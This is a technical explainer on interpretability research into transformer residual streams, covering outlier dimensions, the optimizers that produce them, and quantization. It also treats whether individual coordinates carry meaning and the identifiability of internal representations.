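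SGD is too slow to be a practical replacement, so Kaul and colleagues designed *OrthoAdam*. Each set of weights gets its own random rotation Q, which never changes. At each step the optimizer

1. rotates the gradient, ḡ = Qg
2. applies Adam's running averages and division to ḡ, which gives a step s̄
3. rotates the step back, s = Qᵀs̄, and applies it to the weights

The network itself contains no rotation. Adam still treats some directions in weight space specially, but these are now random and unrelated to the stream's axes. The 130-million-parameter model learned about as fast as with ordinary Adam, and its kurtosis fell from 140 to 3.0.

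OrthoAdam did this only in combination with two changes to the architecture. One was the single-scale normalization, and the other was a change to the attention formula. The weights with which a head averages over tokens normally add up to 1, so a head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant, and it often attends to the first token. Kaul and colleagues added 1 to the denominator of the formula for these weights, so that a head could attend to almost nothing. Under OrthoAdam, kurtosis rose to 323 when they restored the usual attention formula, and to 381 when they restored a separate scale for each coordinate. Much of the problem with ordinary attention came from the first token, where GPT-2 models have their most extreme activations. Adam is therefore a cause of outlier dimensions, but removing its dependence on the native axes isn't always enough to prevent them.

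In other experiments, He and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. Lower learning rates produced smaller outliers, as did a larger ε, which makes the division in Adam's update more even across weights. Replacing Adam with SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam in axes computed from the gradients, also reduced outliers, cutting their measure of kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 in a 125-million-parameter model. But outliers also shrank when they kept Adam and removed the standard normalization layers, with other changes to keep training stable. In models with 7 billion parameters, peak kurtosis was then below 10, compared with an average of over 600 across the layers of a standard model.

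This result is possible even though normalization with a single scale treats all directions alike, because something can make outliers larger without choosing which axes they lie on. He and colleagues found the largest outliers in layers where activations for different tokens had become nearly parallel, and so shared a large component. Plausibly, the architecture affects how large this component becomes, while Adam pushes it toward a native axis. Nobody has yet worked out in detail how Adam's steps do this.

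### Why outliers matter for compression

Engineers care about outlier dimensions mainly because they interfere with *quantization*, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and computation. With 4 bits, a simple scheme can use the whole numbers from −7 to 7, multiplied by a common scale that fits the largest value. If the largest value is 20, the stored values are about 2.9 apart, and anything between about −1.4 and 1.4 rounds to zero. That includes about 85% of the 1,279 ordinary coordinates in the example. After a random rotation, the largest value would be around 4 and the stored values would be less than 0.6 apart.

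Large weights cause the same difficulty, and Kaul and colleagues found that a model's largest weights tend to be those that act on its outlier dimensions. They measured the damage by *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. When they reduced the weights of a 1.4-billion-parameter GPT-2 model to 4 bits each, its perplexity rose from 13.4 to about 3,578. For a model trained with OrthoAdam and the changed attention formula, it rose only from 13.3 to 13.6. The benefit was much smaller in a 130-million-parameter Llama 2 model, where perplexity rose from 17.4 to 21.5 with standard training and from 17.3 to 19.7 with the new method.

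### Muon

Adam no longer dominates completely. *Muon*, an optimizer introduced in 2024, adjusts each layer's weights together as a matrix. Qu and colleagues note that developers have used it to train models with up to a trillion parameters, including Kimi K2. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* that activations in models trained with Muon spread information more evenly over perpendicular directions.

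Muon first averages past gradients into a matrix M. Any matrix can be written as M = PΣQᵀ, where the columns of P and of Q are perpendicular and have length 1, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of nonnegative numbers, the singular values. Muon replaces every nonzero singular value with 1 and uses the result as its step:

PΣQᵀ → PQᵀ

If we rotate the stream by R, the gradients of a matrix that writes to it are also multiplied by R, so M becomes RM = (RP)ΣQᵀ. The new step is RPQᵀ, the old step multiplied by R. For a matrix that reads from the stream, the rotation acts on the other side and the same argument applies. Real implementations approximate PQᵀ by repeatedly multiplying M by a polynomial in MMᵀ. Since (RM)(RM)ᵀ = R(MMᵀ)Rᵀ, this approximation also commutes with rotation.

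One might therefore expect a model trained with Muon to have no outlier dimensions. But developers usually keep Adam for some parameters, including the embeddings. The native axes can influence training through those. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, measured the effect by training 1.4-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens:

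| Most weight matrices | Embeddings | Change to the architecture | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | none | 1,818.56 |
| Muon | Adam | none | 1,575.12 |
| Muon | Muon | none | 361.35 |
| Muon | Adam | single-scale normalization | 66.69 |
| Muon | Adam | extra matrices next to the embeddings | 703.23 |
| Muon | Adam | both changes | 0.04 |

Using Muon in the usual way reduced excess kurtosis by only 13%. Using it for the embeddings too reduced it far more, but a lot remained. The outliers disappeared only when Park and colleagues combined Muon with both architectural changes. The extra matrices sit after the input embeddings and before the output scores, where they can mix coordinates. Engineers can merge them into the neighbouring weights after training. Park and colleagues suggest that outliers that begin in any part of the network spread to the rest.

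No run combined Adam with both changes, so the table can't show how much of the final result depends on Muon. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) makes the general point that the optimizer's contribution still has to be separated from the architecture's. Other evidence suggests that normalization alone would not have been enough, since Elhage and colleagues and Kaul and colleagues used Adam to train models with single-scale normalization, and those models still had large outliers.

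The outlier-free model kept the ordinary attention formula, and many of its heads still attended heavily to the first token. Heavy attention to the first token therefore doesn't have to produce outliers, even though OrthoAdam failed to remove them without a different formula. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) proposes a more systematic approach, in which every layer's optimizer, including the one for the embeddings, must commute with that layer's symmetries.

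Having fewer outliers doesn't reliably make a model easier to compress. Park and colleagues trained a model with their full method on a trillion tokens, and after reduction to 4 bits it averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, against 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found that fine-tuned models lost less accuracy with Muon than with Adam on six of eight benchmarks. But *Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for models trained to the same loss with different optimizers, then reduced to 4-bit weights and activations. At 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy was 62.5% with a variant of Adam and 47.8% with Muon, although Muon consistently gave the smallest ratio of the largest coordinate to the median one. Shampoo, another optimizer that commutes with rotation, gave the highest ratio and lost the least accuracy. Vlassis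 and colleagues explain this by how rounding errors build up from layer to layer, which a measurement of outliers in one layer can't capture.

The Shampoo result also seems to conflict with He and colleagues, who found that optimizing in Shampoo's axes greatly reduced outliers. The results might differ because the two groups looked in different places. Vlassis and colleagues measured activations at the end of the network, where He and colleagues found that the most extreme outliers rarely occur.

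### Rotating the outliers away

Engineers can also leave training unchanged and deal with the outliers afterwards. QuaRot applies random rotations to a trained model to spread out the outliers before quantization, and a later method, SpinQuant, learns which rotations to use. Park and colleagues compared them on a model trained with Adam. Rounding its weights and activations to 4 bits without rotation gave a perplexity of 14,476. Changing only the coordinates in which the rounding took place reduced this to 16.6 with QuaRot and 14.9 with SpinQuant.

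This works well in the residual stream because the neighbouring weights can absorb the rotation, so it adds no computation when the model runs. Elsewhere, the architecture limits which rotations the weights can absorb. *GaugeQuant* (2026) rotates the values that attention heads copy between tokens, but leaves queries and keys alone because rotary position encoding permits too few rotations there to help much. Between an MLP layer's nonlinearity and its output matrix, the weights can't absorb the whole rotation, so the computer has to carry out part of it every time the model runs.

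Whoever controls the weights could use the same procedure to remove the outlier dimensions from the stream without changing the model's behaviour, so nobody could recognize the model's internal state by those dimensions. But the activations would still be unusually large along the same directions, which would now be at an angle to the axes. A reader could find them again by looking for the directions of greatest variance instead of checking one coordinate at a time.

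## Whether individual coordinates carry meaning

An outlier dimension has unusually large values, but it doesn't have to represent anything, and a coordinate with values of ordinary size might represent something important. To find out what a coordinate represents, researchers have to compare it with something outside the network.

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, distinguish two claims that such comparisons can support. *Convergence* means that independently trained networks develop coordinates that respond to the same inputs in the same way. *Content* means that a coordinate tracks a property people can name, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. Two networks could share a coordinate that nobody can describe, and one network could have a coordinate for grammaticality that no other network has.

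### An early dispute over image classifiers

Researchers used to interpret a unit in an image classifier by looking at the images that activated it most. These are the images x with the largest h(x) · eᵢ, where h(x) is a layer's activation for x and eᵢ is the native axis of unit i. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) repeated this with a random direction v in place of eᵢ.

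In a network trained on handwritten digits, the images that most strongly activated one unit shared a diagonal stroke, and the images that scored highest along one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet, which classifies photographs, gave similar results. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that individual units are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning lies in the space as a whole.

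They judged this by eye, and similar-looking top images are weak evidence. A trained classifier tends to place similar images near each other, so the images farthest out in any direction will probably have something in common. A direction could also respond more weakly to many unrelated images, which nobody would notice by looking only at the top few.

In 2017, David Bau and colleagues introduced *network dissection*, which replaces this visual judgement with a measurement. The method compares each unit's activity with labelled visual concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes, and gives the unit the label that fits best. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports that networks were more interpretable in their own units than in an equally powerful random basis. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020)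 found units that matched the concept "tree" in networks that classify scenes and in networks that generate them, although nobody had taught either kind about trees.

The dissection results are compatible with what Szegedy and colleagues saw, because random directions can have similar-looking top images and still match a concept less closely than units do. But the results are evidence against the conclusion that units are no better than random directions. However, dissection only tests for concepts on a list, so a unit that tracks something else will look meaningless.

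### Rotating the axes gradually

Convergence can be tested without a list of concepts. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) give two networks the same inputs, pair up the units whose responses are most alike, and average the correlations within the pairs. Then they rotate one network's activations and repeat the measurement. The rotation preserves every distance between activations, so if the average correlation falls, the match between the networks depended on their axes.

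They apply the rotation gradually. Any rotation Q consists of turns within separate planes, and Qᵅ turns each plane by α times its full angle. The axes are native at α = 0 and random at α = 1.

Suppose two networks each have one unit that tracks brightness and one that tracks size, and that brightness and size are uncorrelated and vary equally. In the native axes, each unit correlates perfectly with its match in the other network, so the score is 1. Rotating the first network's axes by 22.5 degrees lowers the best match to 0.92. At 45 degrees, each new coordinate is an equal mixture of brightness and size, and its correlation with either is 0.71. If the two networks' axes had been unrelated, a random rotation would have been as likely to raise the score as to lower it.

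The score also depends on how the units are paired. The simplest rule pairs each unit with its best match, even if several units share a partner, which can make a wide network look similar to very different networks. Suppose networks X and Y are the same size and have nothing in common, and Z contains a copy of every unit in both. Under this rule, X and Y both match Z perfectly. Khosla and Williams use *soft matching*, which gives each network the same total weight, divides it equally among the network's units and requires all of it to be matched. Half of Z's units then have no good partner in X, so X and Z score 0.5.

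Khosla and Williams found that the score fell steadily with rotation, in both early and late layers, when they compared image classifiers with different random starting weights, architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16) or training photographs. They add that most hidden units have no meaning that anyone has recognized, so their result is evidence that networks converge on similar coordinates, but doesn't show what those coordinates represent.

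### Axes can matter without being unique

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with this. They first confirmed Godfrey and colleagues' finding that later layers can't learn to undo a rotation applied just before a nonlinearity. In an image classifier with 92% accuracy, rotating and freezing the early layers raised the error about as much as giving them random weights.

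Brown and colleagues then compared networks trained from different starting points. They reordered one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible, then measured the correlation between them. The correlation was far from perfect and hardly changed when they made the networks up to 32 times wider. Except at the narrowest widths, two trained networks matched each other less well than two untrained ones. They concluded that many different bases work equally well, though a network can't use just any basis.

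Khosla and Williams test whether native axes agree better than rotated ones, while Brown and colleagues test whether agreement is close to perfect and whether training increases it. Axes can agree more than chance would predict and still agree poorly. Raw agreement also depends on more than the axes. For example, if most units in two untrained networks responded to an image's overall brightness, the units would match well across the networks, but they would match almost as well after a rotation.

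Brown and colleagues also got the axes of separate networks more closely aligned by copying the first two blocks of a trained network into a new one, freezing them and training the remaining layers from scratch. The later layers' units matched those of the original network much better, in both a convolutional network and an image transformer. They propose this as an efficient way to keep the same axes from one training run to the next, which would make it easier to reuse what people have learned about individual units.

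### A small, consistent effect in language models

De Varda and colleagues were the first to run the gradual-rotation test on language models, in November 2026. They tested 12 models from six families, with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. Nine were transformers and three were Mamba models, which don't use attention. They studied the coordinates of the residual stream, where the architecture gives no reason to expect meaningful axes.

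To compare two models, they ran both on 627 sentences and averaged each coordinate over the tokens of each sentence. For each coordinate in one model, they found the most strongly correlated coordinate in the other, then measured that pair's correlation on held-out sentences. This simple pairing rule favours wide networks, but rotation doesn't change width, so width can't explain a difference between native and rotated axes. They also standardized every coordinate and left out each sentence's first token, whose activations were often far larger and had inflated the results. These steps make it less likely that a few outlier dimensions account for the effect.

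Average agreement was 0.27 in the native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation, a difference of 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). Two coordinates with a correlation of 0.27 share about 7% of their variance, and with a correlation of 0.25 they share about 6%. But agreement fell with rotation in all 12 comparisons. The comparisons are not independent, because they all included the same model, Pythia-160M. Its closest match was a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed, with a native score of 0.30. Rotation lowered that score about as much as it lowered the others, so the shared axes don't depend on the two models having the same architecture.

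De Varda and colleagues then replaced the second model with recordings of human brain activity. In two experiments, volunteers had read the same sentences while a scanner measured activity in small volumes of the brain, called voxels, within regions that process language. The researchers matched each voxel to the single model coordinate that best predicted its activity. Rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. The correlation fell for all 12 models in both experiments. These correlations are tiny partly because the recordings are noisy. When a volunteer read the same sentences in two sessions, a typical voxel's responses correlated at only about 0.1 between sessions.

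They tested content by replacing the second model with labels or ratings for five kinds of linguistic property:

- whether a made-up word has the right ending
- whether a sentence is grammatical, for 12 kinds of grammatical error
- whether a thing is in the right category, as in "caterpillars, and other insects" rather than "caterpillars, and other gems"
- how strongly people associate a word with each of six senses
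- how pleasant, exciting and controllable people find what a word refers to

For each one, they also searched for the rotation that gave the highest score.

| Property | Average gain of native over random axes | Models with a gain | Score of the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.679 |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.782 |
| Categories | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.589 |
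| Senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.583 |
| Emotion | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.598 |

The native axes beat random ones on average for every property, but the best rotation scored far higher than the native axes in every model. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the native axes *partially canonical*. The scores in the table come from a single rotation of each layer, used for all the properties at once, so the best rotation's advantage doesn't depend on choosing a different rotation for each property. Rotations fitted to one property at a time did no better.

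A high score for the best rotation is not very surprising. When there is only one label to predict, choosing a rotation amounts to choosing a direction for one axis, as fitting a linear probe does. The five properties involve only 23 labels and ratings in total, while the stream has at least several hundred dimensions, so a single rotation can point a separate axis at nearly every one of them. The last column is therefore roughly what linear probes could achieve, and the gap between it and the native score shows how much is lost by reading one coordinate instead of a well-chosen direction.

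The brain comparison is different because it had hundreds of voxels to match and little data to fit a rotation with. When de Varda and colleagues used all the language voxels, the scores in one experiment were 0.037 for random axes, 0.044 for native axes and 0.057 for the best rotation, which puts the native axes about a third of the way from random to best. De Varda and colleagues note that earlier work found native axes much closer to the best rotation in image-recognition networks and in the parts of the human brain that handle perception. They suggest that language may need each unit to take part in more computations.

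### When and why the axes become special

The developers of the Pythia models saved copies throughout training, so De Varda and colleagues could compare them at 29 points. They used pairs of models that differed only in their random seed, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Before training, the native axes had an average advantage of 0.003, which was not statistically significant. By the end of training, the advantage had grown in all five sizes and averaged 0.014. Most of the growth came late, after about 60 billion tokens, and the advantage was still growing when training ended.

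In the four larger sizes, raw agreement for native, random and best axes peaked within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, then dropped and only partly recovered. The advantage of the native axes grew slowly throughout. So raw agreement can fall during training while the native axes' advantage grows, which may also have happened in the image classifiers that Brown and colleagues studied.

It isn't clear why this happens in the residual stream. Yamins and Nayebi's *Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers an explanation for layers with a nonlinearity. Hard tasks have few solutions, so networks that learn the same hard task tend to arrive at similar ones, and if a nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, this similarity extends to single units. De Varda and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't predict special axes in the stream, where no such nonlinearity acts. They suggest that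 Adam, which adjusts each weight separately, may lead some stream coordinates to take most of their input from a few MLP neurons. If those neurons resemble neurons in other models, the coordinates would too. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, models trained with Muon might have a smaller advantage. The study didn't compare optimizers.

### What the effect is good for

The stream's native coordinates are a poor substitute for directions learned from data when the goal is to detect a property. They beat random directions by only a few hundredths, while a linear probe does much better. The grammar result is the most extreme, with native coordinates gaining only 0.018 over random ones while the best rotation reaches 0.782.

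The native axes do make it easier for a researcher to narrow a probe down to a small set of coordinates, even though no single coordinate is enough. De Varda and colleagues fitted linear probes to the same properties and measured the kurtosis of the probe weights, which is high when a few coordinates carry most of the weight. They standardized each coordinate first so that differences in scale wouldn't affect the result. In every model, the weights were more concentrated in the native axes than after random rotations. The researchers think this concentration might also stop computations from interfering with each other, but they didn't test that.

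The result also affects how people compare networks. Most standard similarity measures give the same answer however either network's activations are rotated. They can show whether two models arrange inputs in the same way, but not whether their individual coordinates agree.

The weak effect in the residual stream doesn't settle how useful it is to study single neurons in MLP layers, where the nonlinearity privileges the axes by construction. It therefore isn't evidence against the claim by Cammarata and by Tigges and colleagues that most neurons have one main function. De Varda and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which circuits traced through MLP neurons were as sparse as circuits built from the entries of sparse autoencoders. A stream coordinate can also be special without having only one function. It can respond to several unrelated things, as we would expect from *superposition*, and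 still track one of them better than a random direction does.

Rotating the stream would remove this small advantage, as it removes outlier dimensions, because the new coordinates would match other models' coordinates no better than random directions do.

### Directions that are special because of what they do

Two projects from 2026 use "privileged" for directions that a model uses in a special way, whether or not they lie near a native axis. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, starts from the token that a model is about to predict. The matrix U, which turns the final stream into scores, has one row per token, and the predicted token's row is a direction in the stream. Guda calls this direction a "content-defined privileged anchor" because it changes with the prediction.

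Guda removes this direction from the activations and sorts what remains by how much it varies between prompts. In tests on 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, the group of directions that varied most had about four effective dimensions for short questions with one-word answers, and this number didn't grow with the width of the stream. Guda then scrambled one group at a time while ten of the models continued short stories. Scrambling the group that varied most changed the text after about 1 token on average, compared with about 6 tokens for the next group and about 23 for a random set of 12 dimensions.

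This is good evidence that directions with more variance affect the output sooner, but weaker evidence that the predicted token's direction organizes the rest. Two random directions in a stream with 4,096 dimensions are usually within a degree or two of perpendicular, so the angles of 84 to 87 degrees that Guda reports between the predicted token's direction and the main directions of variance are less striking than Guda suggests. Removing one direction that is nearly perpendicular to the main variance also changes that variance very little, so the groups must be close to those from an ordinary ranking by variance. However, Guda found that one geometric measure, of how tightly activations cluster, changed more steeply from group to group than under an ordinary ranking, especially with diverse prompts. As Guda acknowledges, a proper control would repeat the analysis with the directions of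 other tokens.

The stronger case comes from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026), which Guda describes as concurrent work. It introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for finding directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. At a given layer, the method measures how much each coordinate of the final stream changes when each coordinate at that layer changes slightly. Averaging these measurements over many positions in 1,000 prompts gives a matrix J. Each row of UJ is the direction for one token in the vocabulary, and multiplying UJ by an activation x scores how strongly x disposes the model to say each token.

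By definition, these directions have some connection to the model's words, so Gurnee and colleagues tested whether other directions that encode the same concept would work equally well. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. They split each item's representation into a small part made up of a few Jacobian-lens directions, which typically held 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder with the other 93% or so. Before the model answered, they replaced one of these parts with the corresponding part for another item in the same category. Replacing the small part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in only 5%.

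The weights also act differently on these directions. In the middle layers, the next MLP layer amplified Jacobian-lens directions about 10 times as much as random ones, but gave no such amplification to the directions in which single neurons write to the stream. Gurnee and colleagues also found attention heads that copied Jacobian-lens directions faithfully from one token to later ones. When they randomly rotated the whole set of directions, keeping the angles between them, they found no heads that copied the rotated set nearly as well.

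The method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The Jacobian-lens directions active at any moment account for at most 10% of an activation's variance.

Unlike the advantage of the native coordinates, this kind of privilege survives a rotation of the stream. If every activation x becomes Rx, then J becomes RJRᵀ and U becomes URᵀ, so UJ becomes UJRᵀ. Applying this to the rotated activation gives

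UJRᵀRx = UJx

and every word gets the same score as before. A frozen copy of the old directions would fail like any frozen probe, but anyone with access to the new weights could compute J again.

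## How many internal codes can serve the same function

Rotating a network's activations preserves every length and angle, so it changes the internal code only in a limited way. Other changes could alter the code much more. The *solution manifold* of a task is the set of all weight settings that solve it equally well, and each setting has its own internal code. Nobody can describe this set completely for most networks, but *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) does so for two-layer linear networks.

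### Two layers without a nonlinearity

Such a network computes a hidden activation h = W₁x and then an output y = W₂h. The output depends only on the product W₂W₁, so a single matrix could compute the same function, but the hidden layer still has an internal code that researchers can study. Braun and colleagues worked out which pairs of matrices minimize the squared error on the training data.

The core of the answer is that, for any invertible matrix Q, we can replace

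- W₁ with QW₁
- W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹

As with a rotation, the two changes cancel, but Q doesn't have to preserve lengths or angles.

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, in which both layers are the identity matrix, so it simply copies its input. Now let

Q = [[1, 9], [0, 1]] and Q⁻¹ = [[1, −9], [0, 1]]

The input (1, 0) still gives the hidden activation (1, 0), but (0, 1) now gives (9, 1). The second layer turns (9, 1) back into (9 − 9, 1) = (0, 1), so the network still copies its input. The two hidden activations were perpendicular, with a cosine of 0, but their cosine is now 9/√82, or about 0.994. Someone who looked only at the hidden layer might conclude that the network treats these inputs as nearly identical. A matrix like Q, which slides points sideways in proportion to their height, is called a *shear*.

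The shear makes the weights larger, raising the sum of their squares from 4 to 166.

Multiplying by Q and its inverse gives the whole solution manifold only if the input and output have the same number of dimensions and the task uses all of them. Otherwise there is more freedom, which the central theorem of Braun and colleagues describes by sorting the input directions into three groups:

- The correct output depends on some directions. The first layer can encode these with any matrix that loses none of them, and the second layer has to undo the encoding.
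- Other directions vary in the training data but don't affect the correct output. The first layer can pass on almost anything about them, as long as the second layer can cancel it.
- Some directions never occur in the training data, so the first layer can do anything with them.

The second layer is also free to do anything with hidden directions that no training input reaches.

Suppose the input is (a, b) and the correct output is a. The hidden units could hold a + 5b and b, and the second layer could recover a by subtracting 5 times the second unit from the first. Both hidden units would depend on b, although the output doesn't. A probe can therefore find information that the network doesn't use.

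### From elephants to a fixed geometry

Braun and colleagues classify the solutions by what they minimise besides the training error. "Size" in this table means the sum of squared entries.

| Class | What it also minimises | Geometry of the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General | nothing | almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | size of the combined matrix W₂W₁ | almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | size of the hidden activations on the training data, plus size of W₂ | fixed up to rotation |
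| Minimum weight norm | size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | fixed up to rotation |

Braun and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task in which a network learns the properties of 16 items arranged in a hierarchy. A pea, for instance, is alive, a plant and a vegetable. The network had 16 hidden units, so its activations for all the items formed a 16 × 16 grid. They found a least-squares solution in which this grid was a picture of an elephant. The network still solved the task, but the similarities between its hidden activations were unrelated to the hierarchy.

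In the minimum-norm solutions, individual activations looked random because the solutions were determined only up to an arbitrary rotation. That rotation didn't affect the dot products between activations, which were all determined by the training data. With minimum representation norm, items close together in the hierarchy had similar activations. With minimum weight norm, the similarities also reflected how the inputs happened to be encoded.

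The same hidden layer can also serve different functions, since the second layer can change while the first stays fixed. This is a problem for researchers who compare networks by predicting one network's activations from weighted sums of another's. When Braun and colleagues tried this, how accurate the predictions were depended more on the classes of the two solutions than on whether the networks computed the same function.

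### What noise and training select

Because so many internal codes can serve the same function, something else must explain why trained networks often have codes that reflect their task. In these linear networks, the explanation can't be better performance on new data or robustness to input noise, because both depend only on the product W₂W₁, which Q leaves unchanged. Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions most robust to input noise are exactly the least-squares solutions, which include the elephant.

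Noise in the weights is different, because it affects each layer separately. Suppose every weight in the copying network is off by a random amount with standard deviation 0.01. Averaged over the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the expected squared error of the output is about 0.0001 times the sum of squared weights, which is 0.0004 for the original network and 0.0166 for the sheared one. The sheared network subtracts one large number from another to get a small result, so small errors in its weights matter more. In general, Braun and colleagues find that the solutions most robust to weight noise all have minimum representation norm and share the same geometry up to rotation.

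These theorems don't depend on how a network reached its solution. Training often favours small weights, either through an explicit penalty or as a side effect of gradient descent, and this would push the network towards minimum-norm solutions. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) prove that for a family of deep linear networks trained with SGD, every layer of one network ends up matching every layer of another up to a rotation, even if the two have different widths, depths and training data. Most of the equally good solutions don't have this property. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) reports the same match in two linear networks trained on differently transformed images of handwritten digits. Ziyin and Chuang also list at least six ways in which the match can fail, so it doesn't hold for all networks. But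 it suggests that ordinary training reaches only a small share of the possible solutions, and that a network would develop an unusual internal code only if something pushed it towards one.

### Adding a nonlinearity

Nobody has fully described the solution manifold for nonlinear networks, even those with two layers. Braun and colleagues therefore tested particular changes in a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits.

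In one test, an optimizer reshaped the hidden activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the label the network gave any training image. Only those labels had to stay the same, so the scores behind them and the network's behaviour on new images could change.

They also made changes that leave the output exactly the same on the data:

- scaling up a neuron's incoming weights and scaling down its outgoing weights to match
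- adding neurons with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero
- duplicating neurons and halving the outgoing weights of both copies
- changing how the network responds to input directions that never occur in the data

After these changes, the similarities between hidden activations no longer showed the task's structure, and none of the changes raised the test error when there was almost no noise. Each of the first three changes made weight noise more damaging, though the damage was smaller with duplicated neurons because their errors partly averaged out. Only the last change made input noise more damaging. The linear results therefore carry over fairly well.

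However, the exact changes disguise less than the similarities suggest. The original neurons remain, and each still responds to the same inputs, even if its scale has changed or irrelevant neurons surround it. A researcher would still find them by studying neurons individually, though comparing whole hidden layers could be misleading.

### Linear identifiability

A language model's output severely restricts its internal code at the last layer, even though the model has far more layers than these networks. Let h be the final activation for some text, just before the output matrix U, and let uₐ be the row of U for token a. The probability of token a is proportional to exp(uₐ · h).

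Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider two models that give exactly the same probabilities for every text. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens a and b must then be the same in both. Taking logarithms gives

(u′ₐ − u′_b) · h′ = (uₐ − u_b) · h

where the primes mark the second model. If h has d dimensions, we can choose d pairs of tokens and stack the differences between their rows into two matrices, D and D′. Then D′h′ = Dh, and so

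h′ = D′⁻¹D h

The matrix A = D′⁻¹D is the same for every text, so the two models' final activations can differ only by an invertible linear transformation, whatever happens in the earlier layers. This property is called *linear identifiability*. The copying example showed that such a difference is possible. If a linear probe can read a property from one model's final activations, a refitted linear probe can read it from the other's.

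The proof needs D and D′ to be invertible, which means the rows of U must differ from each other in every direction. This is usually easy to satisfy. The smallest GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and only 768 dimensions. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) shows that without this condition, the transformation is linear only on the part of the activation that affects the output. If U ignores some direction, the model can store anything there, in any form.

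Roeder and colleagues tested the theorem on four sizes of GPT-2, using about 2,000 sentences. These models don't give identical probabilities, so the experiment tested whether the theorem holds approximately. The models' final activations were much closer to being linear transformations of each other than their activations from three earlier layers were. In image models, the match improved with more training data and wider networks.

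### When outputs are almost the same

In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two models can have an arbitrarily small *KL divergence* while their final activations are far from being linear transformations of each other. KL divergence measures the difference between the models' outputs, and it is the quantity that training on next-token prediction effectively reduces.

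For example, a classifier's labels might point in different directions from the centre of a circle, with the activation for each input lying near the direction of its label. Shuffling the labels around the circle, and moving each group of activations with its label, produces a second classifier that gives every input the same label as the first. Only the probabilities of the wrong labels change, because each label has new neighbours. Making the label vectors longer shrinks those probabilities towards zero, and with them the KL divergence between the two classifiers. But for some shuffles, no linear transformation turns one arrangement into the other. The same paper found that image classifiers with similar accuracy sometimes differed through a similar mechanism.

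*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows that a stricter comparison, between logits, restores the guarantee. Logits are the scores uₐ · h before the model turns them into probabilities. If two models' logits are close enough, their final activations must be close to linear transformations of each other. A small KL divergence guarantees close logits only if no probability is too small. If every probability is at least τ, the squared distance between the logits is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. For τ = 0.00001, that factor is about 53 million, so this bound is useless in practice.

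*Distillation* trains a student model to copy a teacher's outputs. On an image dataset, students trained to reduce the KL divergence didn't keep concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher. Students trained to match the teacher's logits preserved them much better. Nobody was trying to hide anything, so this is good evidence that two models can closely agree in their outputs while using different internal codes. Language models probably have less freedom to differ in this way, because many texts have several plausible next words whose probabilities the model has to get right.

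There is also a result for earlier layers. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, show that two models' activations there must match up to a rotation and a shift, with an error that depends on how much the later layers distort distances. If these layers stretch or shrink distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the error is at most a constant times

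√(2L + L²)

With L = 0.01, the square root is about 0.14. In the sheared copying network, the second layer stretches some distances by a factor of about 9.1, so the square root is also about 9.1, and the theorem allows 64 times as much error as it does when L = 0.01. The guarantee is therefore weak when the later layers have to undo a strong distortion. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that L is also difficult to measure in real networks.

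### Choosing an inner product

Linear identifiability leaves the matrix A, and therefore angles, undetermined. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that this makes ordinary cosine similarity hard to justify. As with the queries and keys in an attention head, we can multiply every row vector of U by an invertible matrix A without changing the model's outputs if we also multiply every final activation by the transpose of A's inverse. The cosine between two concepts could therefore be almost anything.

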